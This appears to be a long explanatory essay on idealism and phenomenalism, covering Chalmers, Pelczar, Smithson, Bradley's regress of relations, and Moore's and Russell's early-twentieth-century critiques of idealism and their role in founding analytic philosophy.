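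Chisholm's argument seems to me decisive against translating statements about objects one at a time, but weaker against the metaphysical thesis. A phenomenalist could say that the totality of possible experiences, including those a doctor would have on examining her, grounds the oak and her nerves together. This could be true even if nobody could translate "oak". Ayer gave up phenomenalism in the 1950s.

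### What explains the possibilities?

Chalmers thinks a different objection matters most. A table looks a certain way from here, would look different but related from over there, and will look much the same tomorrow. A realist explains all this by a single table that causes the experiences. Phenomenalists cannot, because they think the table consists in these truths about possible experience. If nothing lies behind these truths, each is basic. There would then be a separate fundamental fact about how the table would look from each position at each moment, and all these facts would agree for no reason. Chalmers concludes that phenomenalism is extraordinarily complex, and that we should reject it for the same reasons we usually prefer simpler theories.

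This explanatory objection brings back the problem of the cat. Mill can say where someone would have seen the cat at each moment of its walk, but not why these possible sightings form a continuous path. Phenomenalists can reply, as Berkeley did, that something non-physical causes the pattern. But Chalmers notes that once they accept an underlying cause, there is some pressure to identify that cause with the physical world.

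In *Sensorama* (2015), Michael Pelczar defends a view close to Mill's. Mill said that believing in Calcutta means believing that he would have certain sensations if he were suddenly on the banks of the Hooghly. Pelczar's version, which Robert Smithson quotes in *Idealism and Illusions*, changes the condition from being on the banks to having experiences *as of* standing by such a river. This removes the reference to physical places that Chisholm objected to.

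Pelczar agrees that none of the truths about possible experience consists in anything further, but he argues that a relatively small set of them explains the rest. This set makes up the laws of physics and the starting conditions, which naturally necessitate the other truths, much as a realist might derive tomorrow's tides from the law of gravity and today's positions of the sun and moon. Chalmers replies that the smaller set is still enormous. If a law of physics is just a pattern in what people would observe, he argues, it is a remarkable coincidence that the pattern turns up everywhere anyone could look.

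Pelczar concedes that this complexity is a disadvantage, but thinks that views with a separate physical domain have worse problems. His main example comes from relativity, according to which there is no objective fact about whether events in different places happen at the same time. But the elements of an experience, such as a colour and a sound, often seem to be objectively simultaneous. Pelczar infers that consciousness cannot be located in physical spacetime, and eventually that it must ground the physical facts. The obvious materialist reply is that the colour and the sound can *seem* simultaneous without being objectively so. Unless Pelczar can answer that, the problem doesn't look bad enough to justify such a complex theory.

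In *Phenomenalism: A Metaphysics of Chance and Experience* (2023), Pelczar treats physical things as tendencies for experiences to occur. This view has some advantages. Tendencies are not always realized, so an oak need not guarantee an experience of an oak, and many people already accept that a radium atom has a basic chance of decaying. But that chance is a single number, the same for every atom of the same isotope. The tendencies that make up an oak would be vastly more numerous and would all have to fit together, and calling them chances does not explain why they do.

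John Foster, who defended idealism in *The Case for Idealism* (1982) and *A World for Us* (2008), accepted that the order needs an explanation. He thought that our experience is constrained so that it is just as if we lived in a shared physical world, and that the existence of such a world consists in these constraints. Like Berkeley, he held that God is responsible for them. This answers the objection that idealism leaves the order unexplained, but it raises the same question as Berkeley's view about how complex God's mind is.

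Foster also argued that physical space cannot be fundamental, using a thought experiment that Kodaj calls the Scrambled World. Suppose there is a real external space, and everything behaves as if two of its regions had swapped places. Anything that reaches the edge of one region, including light and sound, continues immediately from the edge of the other. Judging by every map, measurement and journey, a town in the first region would then be where the second region is. It seems natural to say that the town is where the maps show it, and so that physical space depends on how things behave and appear, not on the hidden layout. Kodaj concludes from this and a related argument of Foster's that space is not real. But a realist could say that physical space is whatever system of relations governs how things move and interact, and those relations might still exist independently of any mind.

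### Illusions and the Oracle

If facts about experience determine facts about objects, an idealist has to explain how experience can be wrong. For example, a straight stick looks bent when half under water. In *Idealism and Illusions*, Smithson argues that recent idealists have explained such cases only in ways that reintroduce scepticism.

Yetter-Chappell, for example, holds that physical reality is a vast unified experience outside our minds, and that we perceive an object when our own experience overlaps with part of it. A hallucinated dagger is in my experience but not in the larger one. Smithson objects that *all* our experiences might then fail to overlap with it, so idealists are no better placed than realists to rule out a complete illusion. Pelczar says an appearance is deceptive if, given every possible experience, it is not best interpreted as a perception of what it seems to show.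 But these experiences include those of scientists who are keeping a brain alive in a vat and feeding it signals. Given theirs, the brain's experiences of trees are best interpreted as perceptions of a computer at work. Smithson also doubts that there is a single best interpretation, since aliens from a world with red light everywhere might take a white cube under red lamps to be really pink.

Under his own proposal, the Deference Principle, a statement about an object's colour, shape or position is true if ordinary people would judge it true when presented with all the ordinary experiences that they consider relevant. For the stick, these include running a hand along it and pulling it out of the water. People who had all these experiences would judge that the stick is straight, so it is straight.

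"Ordinary" excludes the experiences of scientists outside a vat, so someone who has always been a brain in a vat is right to think there is a cup on the table. Smithson regards this as an advantage, because many idealists have worried that experience could not justify any belief about cups if the truth about cups could vary while all our experiences stayed the same.

In *A New Epistemic Argument for Idealism* (2017), Smithson grants that realists have plausible answers to that worry, including Vogel's, and offers a different argument. If an infallible Oracle told us that a demon causes all our experiences, we might exclaim that there are no apples after all. But within minutes we would be talking about the apple in the kitchen and walking to the bus stop, because we would still need to eat and get to work. People normally give up a belief when they learn that it is false. Smithson thinks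 the best explanation for why we would keep our beliefs about apples and bus stops is that they were never about anything beyond actual and possible experience.

He considers two other explanations. The first is that we might be pretending that there are apples, but people who talk about apples show none of the usual signs of pretence. If you say you have butterflies in your stomach and a child asks how you know they aren't moths, you will explain that you weren't speaking literally. Nobody says that about chairs. The second is that the word "apple" may have changed its meaning. That can happen when people move somewhere new, but in this story we have always been in the same place and go on using the word as before.

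The Oracle story suggests that ordinary talk of apples doesn't depend on any particular theory of what lies behind them. But it doesn't show that there could be apples with *nothing* behind them, since the Oracle says that a demon causes our experiences and keeps them orderly. "Apple" might mean whatever causes apple-experiences, even if the cause is an idea in the demon's mind.

Smithson anticipates this reply and constructs a harder case, a world with only a few particles. One of them has a huge number of properties that encode the masses of all the particles in an ordinary Newtonian world, another encodes their positions, and so on, and together they cause all our usual experiences. Smithson thinks that "apple" could not refer to anything in this world, although people would go on talking about apples. This seems too quick, because the apple could be a complicated pattern in the properties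 of those few particles, as a file can be a pattern spread across a disc.

Smithson also admits that his principle does not help if experience is orderly by pure chance, or if the world began five seconds ago, because there would then be too few facts about what people would experience or would have experienced. More generally, he assumes there are such facts and leaves open what supports them. Even if his account of illusion is right, the explanatory objection is just as serious.

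### Tables in a simulation

In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers argues that ordinary physical words pick things out by their roles. Mass is whatever makes things hard to accelerate, responds to gravity and normally causes sensations of heaviness. A table is whatever holds up the plates, blocks your way and causes table-experiences.

To make this precise, Chalmers uses a method from Frank Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis. A theory that mentions mass and charge can be written as T(mass, charge). Replacing the two words with variables gives ∃φ∃ψ T(φ, ψ), which is true if there are two properties related to each other, and to our experience, in the way the theory describes. The formula leaves open what those properties are like in themselves. Chalmers requires them to be reasonably natural properties with real causal connections, since otherwise almost any large enough collection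 of things would satisfy the formula.

Suppose we have spent our whole lives in a perfect computer simulation. For every table, the computer contains a data structure that causes our table-experiences and interacts with other data structures as a table would with plates and people. It plays the table's role, so on this view it is a table. Chalmers had already argued in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) that lifelong inhabitants of a simulation are mostly right about their world. If they found out about the computer, they would learn what tables are made of, but they would still be right that tables exist.

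This doesn't mean that simulating a thing creates another thing of the same kind. The Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms, but a simulation of it might run on a few grams of circuitry. Chalmers says "mass" refers to whatever plays the mass role for *us*. If we are not in a simulation, the simulated building has only virtual mass. If we have always been in one, our word "mass" has always referred to virtual mass.

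Vogel disagrees, mainly about space. We seem to know what it is to be square in a way that goes beyond "whatever causes experiences of squares", and nothing in the computer need be square in that sense. Chalmers replies that perhaps nothing in the actual world is either. Relativity makes lengths depend on a frame of reference, and some physicists think that space is not fundamental, but there would still be people six feet tall. This is persuasive as a point about what "square" means, but it doesn't refute Vogel's original argument. Even if tables would exist in either case, real space could still be a simpler explanation of our experience than a computer.

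Structuralism doesn't apply to a world in which experiences come in an orderly sequence by coincidence, because nothing in that world plays the role of a table. Chalmers rules out such a world by inference to the best explanation. Russell used the same inference, but he had to show that physical objects explain our experience better than a dream does, which is much harder to defend than Chalmers's claim that some explanation is better than none.

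On this view, idealists are right that the experiences a thing causes help to make it a table, and that there could still be tables if what plays their role were an idea in the mind of a demon or a dreamer. Realists are right that something beyond our own experiences must cause them and must have roughly the structure that physics describes. Mill and Pelczar deny this, so they have to give up either structuralism or their phenomenalism. Berkeley and Foster can accept an outside cause as long as it is a mind. The order in experience is therefore good evidence that something exists besides our own experiences, but a materialist needs a further argument to show that it isn't mental.

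## What did Moore and Russell find wrong with idealism?

Around 1900, the young philosophers G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell turned against the idealism they had learned as students at Cambridge. They aimed to show that idealists had no good reason to think that whatever lies behind our experience is mental, not to prove that it is material. Russell later recalled that it felt like escaping from prison to be able to think that grass is green and that the stars would exist if nobody were aware of them (quoted in Passmore's *A Hundred Years of Philosophy*, 1957).

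Absolute idealism dominated British universities at the time, and its leading defender was F. H. Bradley. He first argued that reality cannot consist of many separate things, because they would have to be related and relations make no sense. He then argued that the single thing that exists consists of experience. The two steps are independent, since someone could think that reality is a single physical whole, or could agree with J. M. E. McTaggart, who taught both Moore and Russell, that it consists of many minds. Russell's arguments about relations bear mainly on the first step, and Moore's most famous essay bears on the second.

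### Bradley's case against relations

Bradley, in *Appearance and Reality* (1893), considers a lump of sugar that is white, hard and sweet. The lump isn't any one of these qualities, and it isn't just the three of them listed separately, since something has to unite them. If we say that there is a further thing that has the qualities, we can't say what it is apart from them. A more promising answer is that the lump consists of the qualities standing in a certain relation. Bradley replies that we can't understand relations either with or without the things they relate:

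1. Qualities need relations. If white and hard are two qualities, they must differ, and difference is a relation.
2. But a quality in a relation has two sides. The relation depends on it, and it also depends partly on the relation for being what it is. Something must relate these two sides, each of which then has two sides of its own, and so on without end.
3. A relation with nothing to relate is an empty phrase.
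4. A relation that exists alongside the things it relates must somehow connect with them. That takes a new relation, which also has to connect with them, and so on without end.

Step 4 is the best known. Suppose an oak stands beside a pond. If "beside" is a third item, we have the oak, the pond and besideness, but this list doesn't amount to an oak beside a pond. Adding an item to join besideness to the other two only makes the list longer. Bradley concludes that thinking in terms of things and relations "must give appearance, and not truth", though we can't manage without it in practice. He then uses this result against space and time. Any region of space, for example, consists of smaller regions in relation to each other, and those consist of smaller ones still, so we never reach the things the relations are supposed to relate.

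C. D. Broad thought this argument so bad that charity required us to look away. He objected that relating things is what relations do, so they don't need anything to attach them. In their entry on Bradley in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), Stewart Candlish and Pierfrancesco Basile reply that Broad misread Bradley. By "real", they say, Bradley meant able to exist independently, as a substance does. He was trying to show that absurdity follows if relations are real in that sense, a view Broad didn't hold either.

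This makes the argument better but also makes it prove less. Even if relations can't exist on their own, an oak could still be beside a pond, and that might be a basic fact that needs no further link. Bradley thought we could understand such a fact only as an aspect of a larger whole, from which we have separated the oak and the pond in thought. He called the complete whole the Absolute. He wrote that it is made of feeling, thought and volition, because there is no other material, and that we contradict ourselves if we try to think of any. This is close to Berkeley's master argument and can be given the same reply, that what we think of need not be part of our thinking. Bradley also said that only his view would harmonise all the facts, which he hoped the rest of the book would bear out.

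### Why "greater than" matters

Russell traced absolute idealism to what he called the axiom of internal relations, that every relation is grounded in the natures of the things it relates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore* gives the example of a coffee cup. If all the cup's relations help make it what it is, then a person who lifts it to her lips changes its relation to everything else and, in a sense, reconfigures the universe. The axiom also supports idealism more directly, because being known is a relation. If all relations are internal, nothing we know can be independent of our knowing it.

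In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), Russell tested this doctrine on asymmetrical relations. A relation is asymmetrical if, whenever *a* has it to *b*, *b* cannot have it to *a*. "Taller than" is asymmetrical, whereas "the same height as" is symmetrical. Suppose an oak is 20 metres tall and a beech is 15. Russell considered two ways of replacing a relation like theirs with properties.

The first is to give each tree a property of its own, so that the oak is 20 metres tall and the beech is 15 metres tall. But the oak is then taller only because 20 is greater than 15, and *being greater than* is another asymmetrical relation. We could instead give the oak the property of *being taller than the beech*, but that only restates the original relation.

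The other way, which Russell attributed to Bradley, is to give a property to the two trees as a pair. We might say that the pair has a height difference of five metres. But the pair would have the same property if the beech were the taller tree. To say which is taller, we have to go back to the individual trees and the relation between them. In Russell's notation, the first proposal replaces *aRb* with *ar*₁ and *br*₂, and the second replaces it with (*ab*)*r*. The second can't distinguish *aRb* from *bRa*, because *a* and *b* form the same whole whichever we mention first.

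Mathematics needs asymmetrical relations because it needs order. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 come in that order because 3 is less than 5 and 5 is less than 7. We can use a symmetrical relation such as "different from" to show that there are three numbers, but not which comes first. Instants, points along a line and quantities need an order too. Russell concluded that philosophers could not give a satisfactory account of mathematics while they denied that any relation is purely external. Mathematicians later defined order in terms of sets, for instance by treating the ordered pair of *a* and *b* as the set {{*a*}, {*a*, *b*}}. But this definition relies on set membership, which is also asymmetrical in standard set theory.

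The argument seems right about reduction, but it doesn't show that "greater than" is external in every sense. Given what 7 and 3 are, 7 must be greater, so their natures may settle the relation even if we can't replace it with properties of each number. Position is a better example of an external relation. If the oak is north of the beech, someone could have planted them the other way round without changing anything in either tree.

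Russell's own account has a similar difficulty. He thought that "the oak is taller than the beech" and "the beech is taller than the oak" have the same constituents, two trees and one relation. If the same constituents always make the same whole, these should be the same proposition. Russell said they differ in which tree the relation goes from. He is surely right, but this means we can't tell what a fact is just by listing its parts, which was Bradley's complaint about the oak and the pond.

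### Did Bradley believe in internal relations?

Candlish and Basile argue that Bradley did not hold the doctrine that Moore and Russell attacked. Russell took it to mean that relations reduce to qualities, while Moore took it to mean that things have their relations necessarily. Bradley can't have accepted Russell's version, because he rejected the idea that every judgement ascribes a predicate to a subject. He complained that the mathematical logic of his day could not represent valid inferences about relations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *F. H. Bradley*, Bradley's own logic gave a natural account of judgements with more than one subject.

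Moore's reading has more basis. Bradley consistently rejected external relations, but he entertained the doctrine of internal relations in *Appearance and Reality*. He clearly repudiated it only in later works, including an essay left unfinished when he died in 1924. His considered view was that neither kind of relation is ultimately real, and that relations exist only within a whole that "can not in the end be resolved into relations and terms".

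Bradley therefore has an answer to Russell's argument about the two trees. Russell's (*ab*) is a whole built up from an oak and a beech, and Bradley denied that reality is built up from anything. But he then has to explain how the whole contains the difference between the oak being taller and the beech being taller, and he said that we can't understand this in detail. He also had to say that "7 is greater than 3" is not completely true. He counted it as true for ordinary purposes, and as much truer than "oxygen is lighter than hydrogen". But he thought that every judgement separates things that are not separate in reality, so a perfect truth would have to be identical with the whole of reality. Anyone who is more certain that 7 is greater than 3 than that Bradley's regress is sound has good reason to look for a mistake in the regress. This is why Russell's appeal to mathematics is persuasive,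 even though he misdescribed Bradley's view.

Moore later diagnosed a fallacy that could make internal relations look unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore* sets out his argument, from a paper he wrote in 1919. Suppose again that the oak is beside the pond. If so, anything that isn't beside the pond isn't the oak. This is a necessary truth, because one and the same thing can't both have a relation and lack it. It is tempting to infer that the oak *had* to be beside the pond, and that a tree growing anywhere else would have been a different tree. Writing □ for "necessarily", we start from

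□(*xRy* → (*z* = *x* → *zRy*))

and slide to

*xRy* → □(*z* = *x* → *zRy*).

Substituting *x* for *z* then gives *xRy* → □*xRy*, which means that a thing has all its relations necessarily. But the earlier step is invalid. It is like inferring that no bachelor could have got married from the fact that bachelors must be unmarried.

In the last part of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell found another source of confusion in the word "nature". If a thing's nature includes every truth about it, then its nature includes its relations. But we can know the thing without knowing all those truths. Someone with a toothache is fully acquainted with the pain and may still have to ask a dentist what is causing it.

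These diagnoses remove two bad reasons for believing in internal relations. They probably don't address Bradley's main reason for believing in the Absolute, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests, was that thought can't represent reality adequately. They also don't apply to idealists who, like McTaggart, believe in many distinct minds.

### Moore's sensation of blue

In "The Refutation of Idealism" (1903), which he reprinted in *Philosophical Studies* (1922), Moore claims only that every argument for idealism needs a certain premise, and that this premise is false. Despite the title, he does not claim to show that idealism itself is false, and he says that reality may be spiritual for all he knows, "and I devoutly hope it is". An argument that depends on a false premise gives no support to its conclusion, however good its other steps are, but the conclusion may still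 be true.

The premise is Berkeley's claim that to be is to be perceived. Moore takes "perceived" to cover thought as well as sensation, so the premise means that whatever exists is experienced. He quotes a recent version from A. E. Taylor, who wrote that what makes any fact real is its presence in sentient experience. Moore thinks idealists need much more argument to get from this premise to the claim that reality is spiritual, but he doesn't examine that argument.

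Moore asks what "is" means in the idealist premise "to be is to be perceived". If the two expressions are synonyms, the premise is just a bad definition. If being experienced is only part of what "real" means, the premise matters only if the rest of what we mean by "real" can't occur without being experienced. So the premise must be that existing and being experienced are different things that necessarily go together, like the claim that whatever is green must be sweet. Moore admits that he can't refute this, but it doesn't seem self-evident to him, and he suspects that people find it so because they confuse things with experiences of them. Someone who thinks yellow is the same thing as the sensation of yellow will naturally conclude that yellow can't exist without being sensed.

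His central argument is meant to expose this confusion:

1. A sensation of blue and a sensation of green are both sensations, so they have something in common. Moore calls it consciousness.
2. They also differ. He calls what differs the object of the sensation, which is blue in one case and green in the other.
3. So a sensation of blue involves both consciousness and blue.
4. Blue is therefore not the same as the sensation of blue, nor the same as the consciousness in it.
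5. So anyone who says that for blue to exist is just for a sensation of blue to exist is confusing a part either with the whole or with another part.

Many idealists would accept that blue differs from the sensation of it, but would say that blue is the *content* of the sensation and can't be separated from it. Moore asks what "content" could mean. Blue is part of the content of a blue bead because it is one of the bead's qualities. If blue were a quality of the sensation in the same way, the sensation would differ from the bead only in having consciousness where the bead has glass, and the awareness itself would be blue. Moore sees no reason to think it is, and is sure only that it is awareness *of* blue. He takes being aware of something to be a unique relation, unlike having a quality. We tend to miss this relation because consciousness is what he calls "diaphanous", so when we try to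 examine the sensation, all we find is the blue.

Moore concludes that there is no problem about how to get outside the circle of our own ideas, because merely having a sensation already puts us outside it. He thinks we are aware of a table in the same way that we are aware of our own experiences, so we have as much reason to believe in the table as in the experiences. He adds that idealists believe in other minds, so they already think they can be aware of things beyond their own experience.

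One of Moore's arguments is weak. He says that idealists must see a difference between yellow and the sensation of yellow, since otherwise they would have no reason to assert that yellow *is* a sensation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out, the same reasoning would count against any informative definition, such as "a bachelor is an unmarried man". The numbered argument doesn't have this fault.

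But the numbered argument shows only that blue and awareness of blue are distinct, and distinct things can be inseparable. A smile is not a face, yet there can't be a smile without a face. Moore accused philosophers who talk of "organic unities" of asserting a distinction and then taking it back. Some of them may have done this, but the smile example shows that two things can be called "distinct but inseparable" without contradiction. Moore does make idealists give a reason for the inseparability. Any who thought it obvious only because they took blue and the sensation of blue to be the same thing now have no reason to believe it.

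It is also doubtful that every idealist needs Moore's premise. Bradley seems to need it for his second stage, where he says that nothing outside sentient experience is real. But a review of *The Refutation of Idealism* (1904), which accepted Moore's main point, noted that only subjective idealism, not Platonic idealism, depends on the premise. Guyer and Horstmann think that the charge of simply confusing knowledge with its object hardly does justice to the elaborate arguments of the late nineteenth-century idealists. Realist idealists can reject the premise, since their reasons for thinking that an electron is mental have nothing to do with anyone perceiving it.

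In the preface to the 1922 reprint, Moore himself called the essay "very confused" and said that it contained "a good many down-right mistakes", without saying what they were.

### Russell on what is "in the mind"

In the fourth chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell makes a similar point more simply. He warns readers against dismissing idealism because it sounds absurd. Physical objects, he argues, may resemble our sense-data no more than the things a catalogue lists resemble the catalogue, so the truth about them is bound to be strange.

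Russell objects that Berkeley used "idea" ambiguously. When we see the colour of a table, the colour is distinct from our act of apprehending it. The act is certainly mental. If we call both ideas, we can easily agree that ideas are in the mind, because we are thinking of the act, and then conclude that the colour is in the mind too. "In the mind" is also ambiguous. We can bear a friend in mind without the friend being inside our minds, since all we need is a thought of him. Similarly, knowing a tree requires only a thought of the tree to be in the mind. If "in the mind" just means "before the mind", everything we apprehend is trivially in the mind, but it needn't be mental.

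Russell agreed with Berkeley that the colour we see when we look at a table depends on the light, on where we stand and on our eyes, and that it would not exist if nobody were looking. But he thought this showed that the colour depends on a relation between the table and our sense organs, which are physical, and not that the colour is mental.

He also answers the argument that matter can't be known to exist because nobody could be acquainted with it. We know of many things we aren't acquainted with. Russell had never met the Emperor of China but judged correctly that there was one. Even if *nobody* is acquainted with a thing, we may be able to infer that something fitting a certain description exists, as Russell had inferred that there was a cat behind his glimpses of one.

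Berkeley anticipated the distinction between act and object. In the *Three Dialogues*, Hylas says that the act of perceiving red and yellow is in him, while the colours are in the tulip. Philonous answers that perceiving isn't an act, because once our eyes are open we can't choose what to see. This doesn't answer Russell, who needs only a difference between awareness and what we are aware of, whether or not awareness is active. Philonous's better reply is that if the object of every sensation could exist without a perceiver, then so could pain. It is hard to see what a pain would be if nobody felt it.

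Moore eventually took this seriously. In a 1942 reply to his critics, he was inclined to think that blue could no more exist unperceived than a headache could exist unfelt, although he still thought that the moon could exist unperceived. Russell had already abandoned the distinction between act and object in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), where he held that the sensation of a patch of colour is the patch itself. He did not return to idealism, because he took the patch to be part of the physical world as well. So an idealist who rejects the distinction needs some further reason to call the patch mental.

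### Does experience have a separate object?

Moore and Russell left idealists with a problem, even if they did not refute idealism. When a woman looks at an oak, the green she notices seems to belong to the leaves and not to her experience. An idealist has to explain what this green is and why it seems distinct from the woman's awareness of it.

One reply is that experience has no object in Moore's sense. The American philosopher C. J. Ducasse proposed in the 1940s that someone who has a sensation of blue "senses bluely". On this view, blue is a way of sensing, as a waltz is a way of dancing. Two dances can have something in common and also differ without each dancer dancing a separate object. Sensations of blue and green can do the same, as Moore's first two steps require, without each containing a consciousness and an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Moore calls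 this the first reasonably robust response to his criticism.

Ducasse's view has trouble with complex experiences. Seeing a red square beside a green circle is different from seeing a green square beside a red circle, but in each case the person senses redly, greenly, squarely and circularly. To tell the two apart, we need to say that in the first case the redness goes with the squareness, and the simplest way to do that is to say that the person seems to see a red square thing. Ducasse's followers can instead posit a single way of sensing for each combination, but then it is less clear why all experiences of red things are alike. If they solve this problem, they will have helped materialists as much as idealists, since sensing bluely could be something that a brain does.

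Other idealists can agree that the green is independent of the woman's awareness but place it in a larger mind. Helen Yetter-Chappell's idealism, on which we perceive things by overlapping with a vast experience outside us, allows for this. Moore could reply that if every experience is an awareness of something distinct from it, then so is the vast one, and its green must be distinct from *its* awareness. To block this reply, the idealist has to say that at least one experience isn't a relation to a separate object. That may be true, but Moore was surely right that we can't just assume it.

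Illusions raise a difficulty for Moore himself that the 1903 essay ignores. Someone looking at a coin from directly above is aware of a circular shape, while someone looking at the same face from the side is aware of an elliptical one. If each is directly aware of the coin's own surface, the surface must be both circular and elliptical, which is impossible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Moore spent about fifteen years trying on and off to defend the view that we directly perceive part of an object's surface, but by 1925 he had conceded that he could not answer arguments like this one. He fell back on the view that we perceive objects indirectly, though he still insisted that we know they exist. This meant giving up his claim that we are aware of tables as directly as we are of our own sensations.

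Some philosophers now keep the relation of awareness but take its object to be a property. They hold that a woman who hallucinates a green leaf is aware of the property of being green, which is abstract and exists whether or not anything in front of her has it. Similarly, the person looking at the coin from the side is aware of an elliptical shape that the coin doesn't have. This view is consistent with what Moore found in the sensation of blue, since the property is distinct from anyone's awareness of it and doesn't depend on that awareness.

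But it no longer supports a material world. Idealists claim only that all concrete facts are facts about minds and what they are aware of, so they can accept abstract properties as readily as they accept numbers. It is a little odd that an abstract property, which has no location, should seem to be spread over a leaf, but this is just as odd for materialists who hold the view. Idealists still have to explain the difference between a leaf that is green and a leaf that only looks green. They can't do so by pointing to the property, because the woman is aware of the same property in both cases.

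## How did the rejection of idealism shape analytic philosophy?

Moore and Russell had argued that idealists lacked good reasons for their view, but they still needed their own account of what exists and how we know it. Their first account was at least as strange as Bradley's, and they gave it up within about ten years. The methods that came with it lasted much longer, and the movement that used them became known as analytic philosophy.

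### A world made of concepts

Moore, in *The Nature of Judgment* (1899), starts from something Bradley had said. When a woman judges that a rose is red, the truth of her judgement depends on what she means, not on whatever mental image she happens to have. Bradley described this meaning as a part of the content of an idea, which the mind has "cut off" from the rest. Moore objects that this leads to a regress:

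1. To cut off part of an idea's content, a thinker must already know something about that content.
2. To know this is already to have made a judgement about the idea.
3. On Bradley's account, that judgement needs a second idea, an idea of the first one, from which the thinker has already cut off a part.
4. Doing that needs a judgement about the second idea, which needs a third idea, and so on.
5. So nobody could judge anything without first making infinitely many other judgements.

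Moore concludes that what we mean, which he calls a concept, is not part of anyone's mental state. Concepts never change, and they are unaffected by whether anyone thinks of them. A proposition is a complex of concepts in a certain relation, so someone who says "this rose is red" is asserting a connection between concepts, not describing their own ideas.

The regress probably doesn't refute Bradley. Thomas Baldwin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Moore, thinks Moore misread Bradley as an empiricist about meaning. Step 1 is also doubtful, since someone can pick out the colour of a rose without first making a judgement about her idea of it. But Moore could have reached his conclusion more simply, since two people can mean the same thing by "red" even though they can't share a mental state.

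Moore then argued that truth does not consist in matching what exists, because 2 + 2 = 4 is true whether or not any two things exist. He treated existence as itself a concept. On his view, saying that a sheet of paper exists means that the concepts that make it up are combined in a certain way with the concept of existence. He therefore took the world to be "formed of concepts", and admitted that this would seem paradoxical and even contemptible.

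On this theory, a true proposition is the fact itself, not a description of it. To know it is to stand in a direct relation to it that leaves it unchanged. Moore's theory thus rules out Kant's view that our minds supply some of the relations we find among things. The historian of philosophy Peter Hylton calls the theory "Platonic Atomism", a label that Guyer and Horstmann adopt in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is Platonic in holding that concepts exist timelessly outside any mind, and atomist in holding that we can know each object separately. MacBride, in *The Return of Metaphysics*, reports that Moore and Russell called it their "New Philosophy" and expected it to sweep away everything before it.

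False propositions were a problem for Moore's view that facts are true propositions. If the proposition that the rose is red is a fact, then the proposition that it is blue should be a fact too, since people can believe either. But there is no such fact. In 1899 Moore said only that different relations between concepts make propositions true or false, and that we have to recognise the difference immediately. By 1910–11 he had decided that this was inadequate, and he stopped identifying facts with true propositions. In his autobiography, which Briceño (2021) quotes, he wrote that he was sure the 1899 article "must have been full of confusions", though he thought there was probably some good in it.

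Guyer and Horstmann find it hard not to call Moore's 1899 theory a form of idealism, because it makes reality consist of non-physical concepts, much as Plato and Hegel did. But if idealists hold that all concrete facts are mental, Moore was not an idealist, since his concepts do not belong to any mind. He was not a materialist either, because he thought that the rose and the woman's idea of it both consist of concepts, which are neither physical nor mental.

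### Analysis and the new logic

If reality consists of many independent things rather than Bradley's single whole, we can learn the truth about one of them without knowing everything else, and we can understand a complex thing by finding its parts. Moore wrote in 1899 that a thing first becomes intelligible when we analyse it into its constituent concepts. Russell later dated his "logical atomism" to this break with idealism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism*.

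Analysis also changed how philosophers worked. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Philosophy*, younger philosophers cared less about what Moore believed than about how he argued. Instead of building a system, he took one narrow question at a time and asked exactly what each proposition meant. Many younger philosophers treated every analysis as a definition of a word, like explaining "brother" as "male sibling", and concluded that philosophy is about language. Moore protested that he had been analysing propositions and concepts, not words.

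Russell's most influential analysis solved a problem that their early theory had created. If the meaning of a sentence is the thing it is about, then "the golden mountain does not exist" seems to need a golden mountain in order to mean anything. In "On Denoting" (1905), Russell replied that the sentence isn't about a mountain. It denies that exactly one thing is a golden mountain. Writing *Gx* for "*x* is a golden mountain", it means

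¬∃*x*(*Gx* ∧ ∀*y*(*Gy* → *y* = *x*)).

No part of this formula stands for the golden mountain. Anyone who believed in a shadowy, non-existent mountain had been misled by grammar, and Russell hoped that logic would clear up other metaphysical problems in the same way.

Russell developed his new logic from the work of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, adding a general theory of relations. Hylton describes in *Russell's Principles of Mathematics* (1990) how Russell used this logic against idealism. Idealists had said that mathematical truths are only relatively true. Russell answered that mathematics is part of logic, a view called logicism, and is therefore as absolutely true as logic itself. Idealists had also claimed that our ordinary beliefs about space and time are contradictory, and Russell used the new logic to argue that there are consistent theories of both.

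For example, Russell could now answer Bradley's complaint that regions of space divide without end. Nineteenth-century mathematicians, especially Georg Cantor, had shown how to treat a line as an infinite collection of points, ordered so that another point always lies between any two. The points have no parts, so they can be the things that spatial relations relate.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects space as incoherent. But a consistent theory of space shows only that such a space is possible, not that there is one outside our minds. An idealist like McTaggart, who believed in many minds, could also use Russell's logic to describe how those minds are related. The new logic therefore removed an important argument for idealism without giving any reason to think that the things it describes are physical.

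### Common sense and Moore's hands

Common sense played little part in the original rejection of idealism. As Baldwin notes in *Moore's rejection of idealism* (1984, online 2009), Moore was at first inclined to reject common sense. But in "A Defence of Common Sense" (1925), he listed truisms he claimed to know for certain, such as that the earth had existed for many years before his body was born. If time is unreal, as Bradley and McTaggart argued, it is hard to see how this could be true. Moore thought the truism was more certain than any premise they could use against it.

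G. E. Moore's most famous appeal to common sense is "Proof of an External World", a lecture he gave in 1939. He spent much of it defining an external object, which he took to be a thing whose existence does not depend on our experience. He then held up his hands, one after the other, saying "here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that external objects exist. He called this proof "perfectly rigorous" because he knew that the premises were true and because the conclusion followed from them.

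Moore said in 1942 that his proof was meant to show that there are material things, not that anyone knows there are, though people often take it to be a failed attempt to refute scepticism. He treated scepticism as a separate problem and did less well with it. In his late paper "Certainty", he conceded, with reservations, that he could not know for certain that he wasn't dreaming.

Baldwin's objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more serious, because it concerns the purpose of Moore's proof. Berkeley agreed that people have hands but disagreed with Moore about what a hand is. Moore himself distinguished between knowing that a proposition is true and knowing its correct analysis. In 1925 he had allowed that a phenomenalist analysis of propositions about physical objects might turn out to be right, and showing that he has hands does not rule this out.

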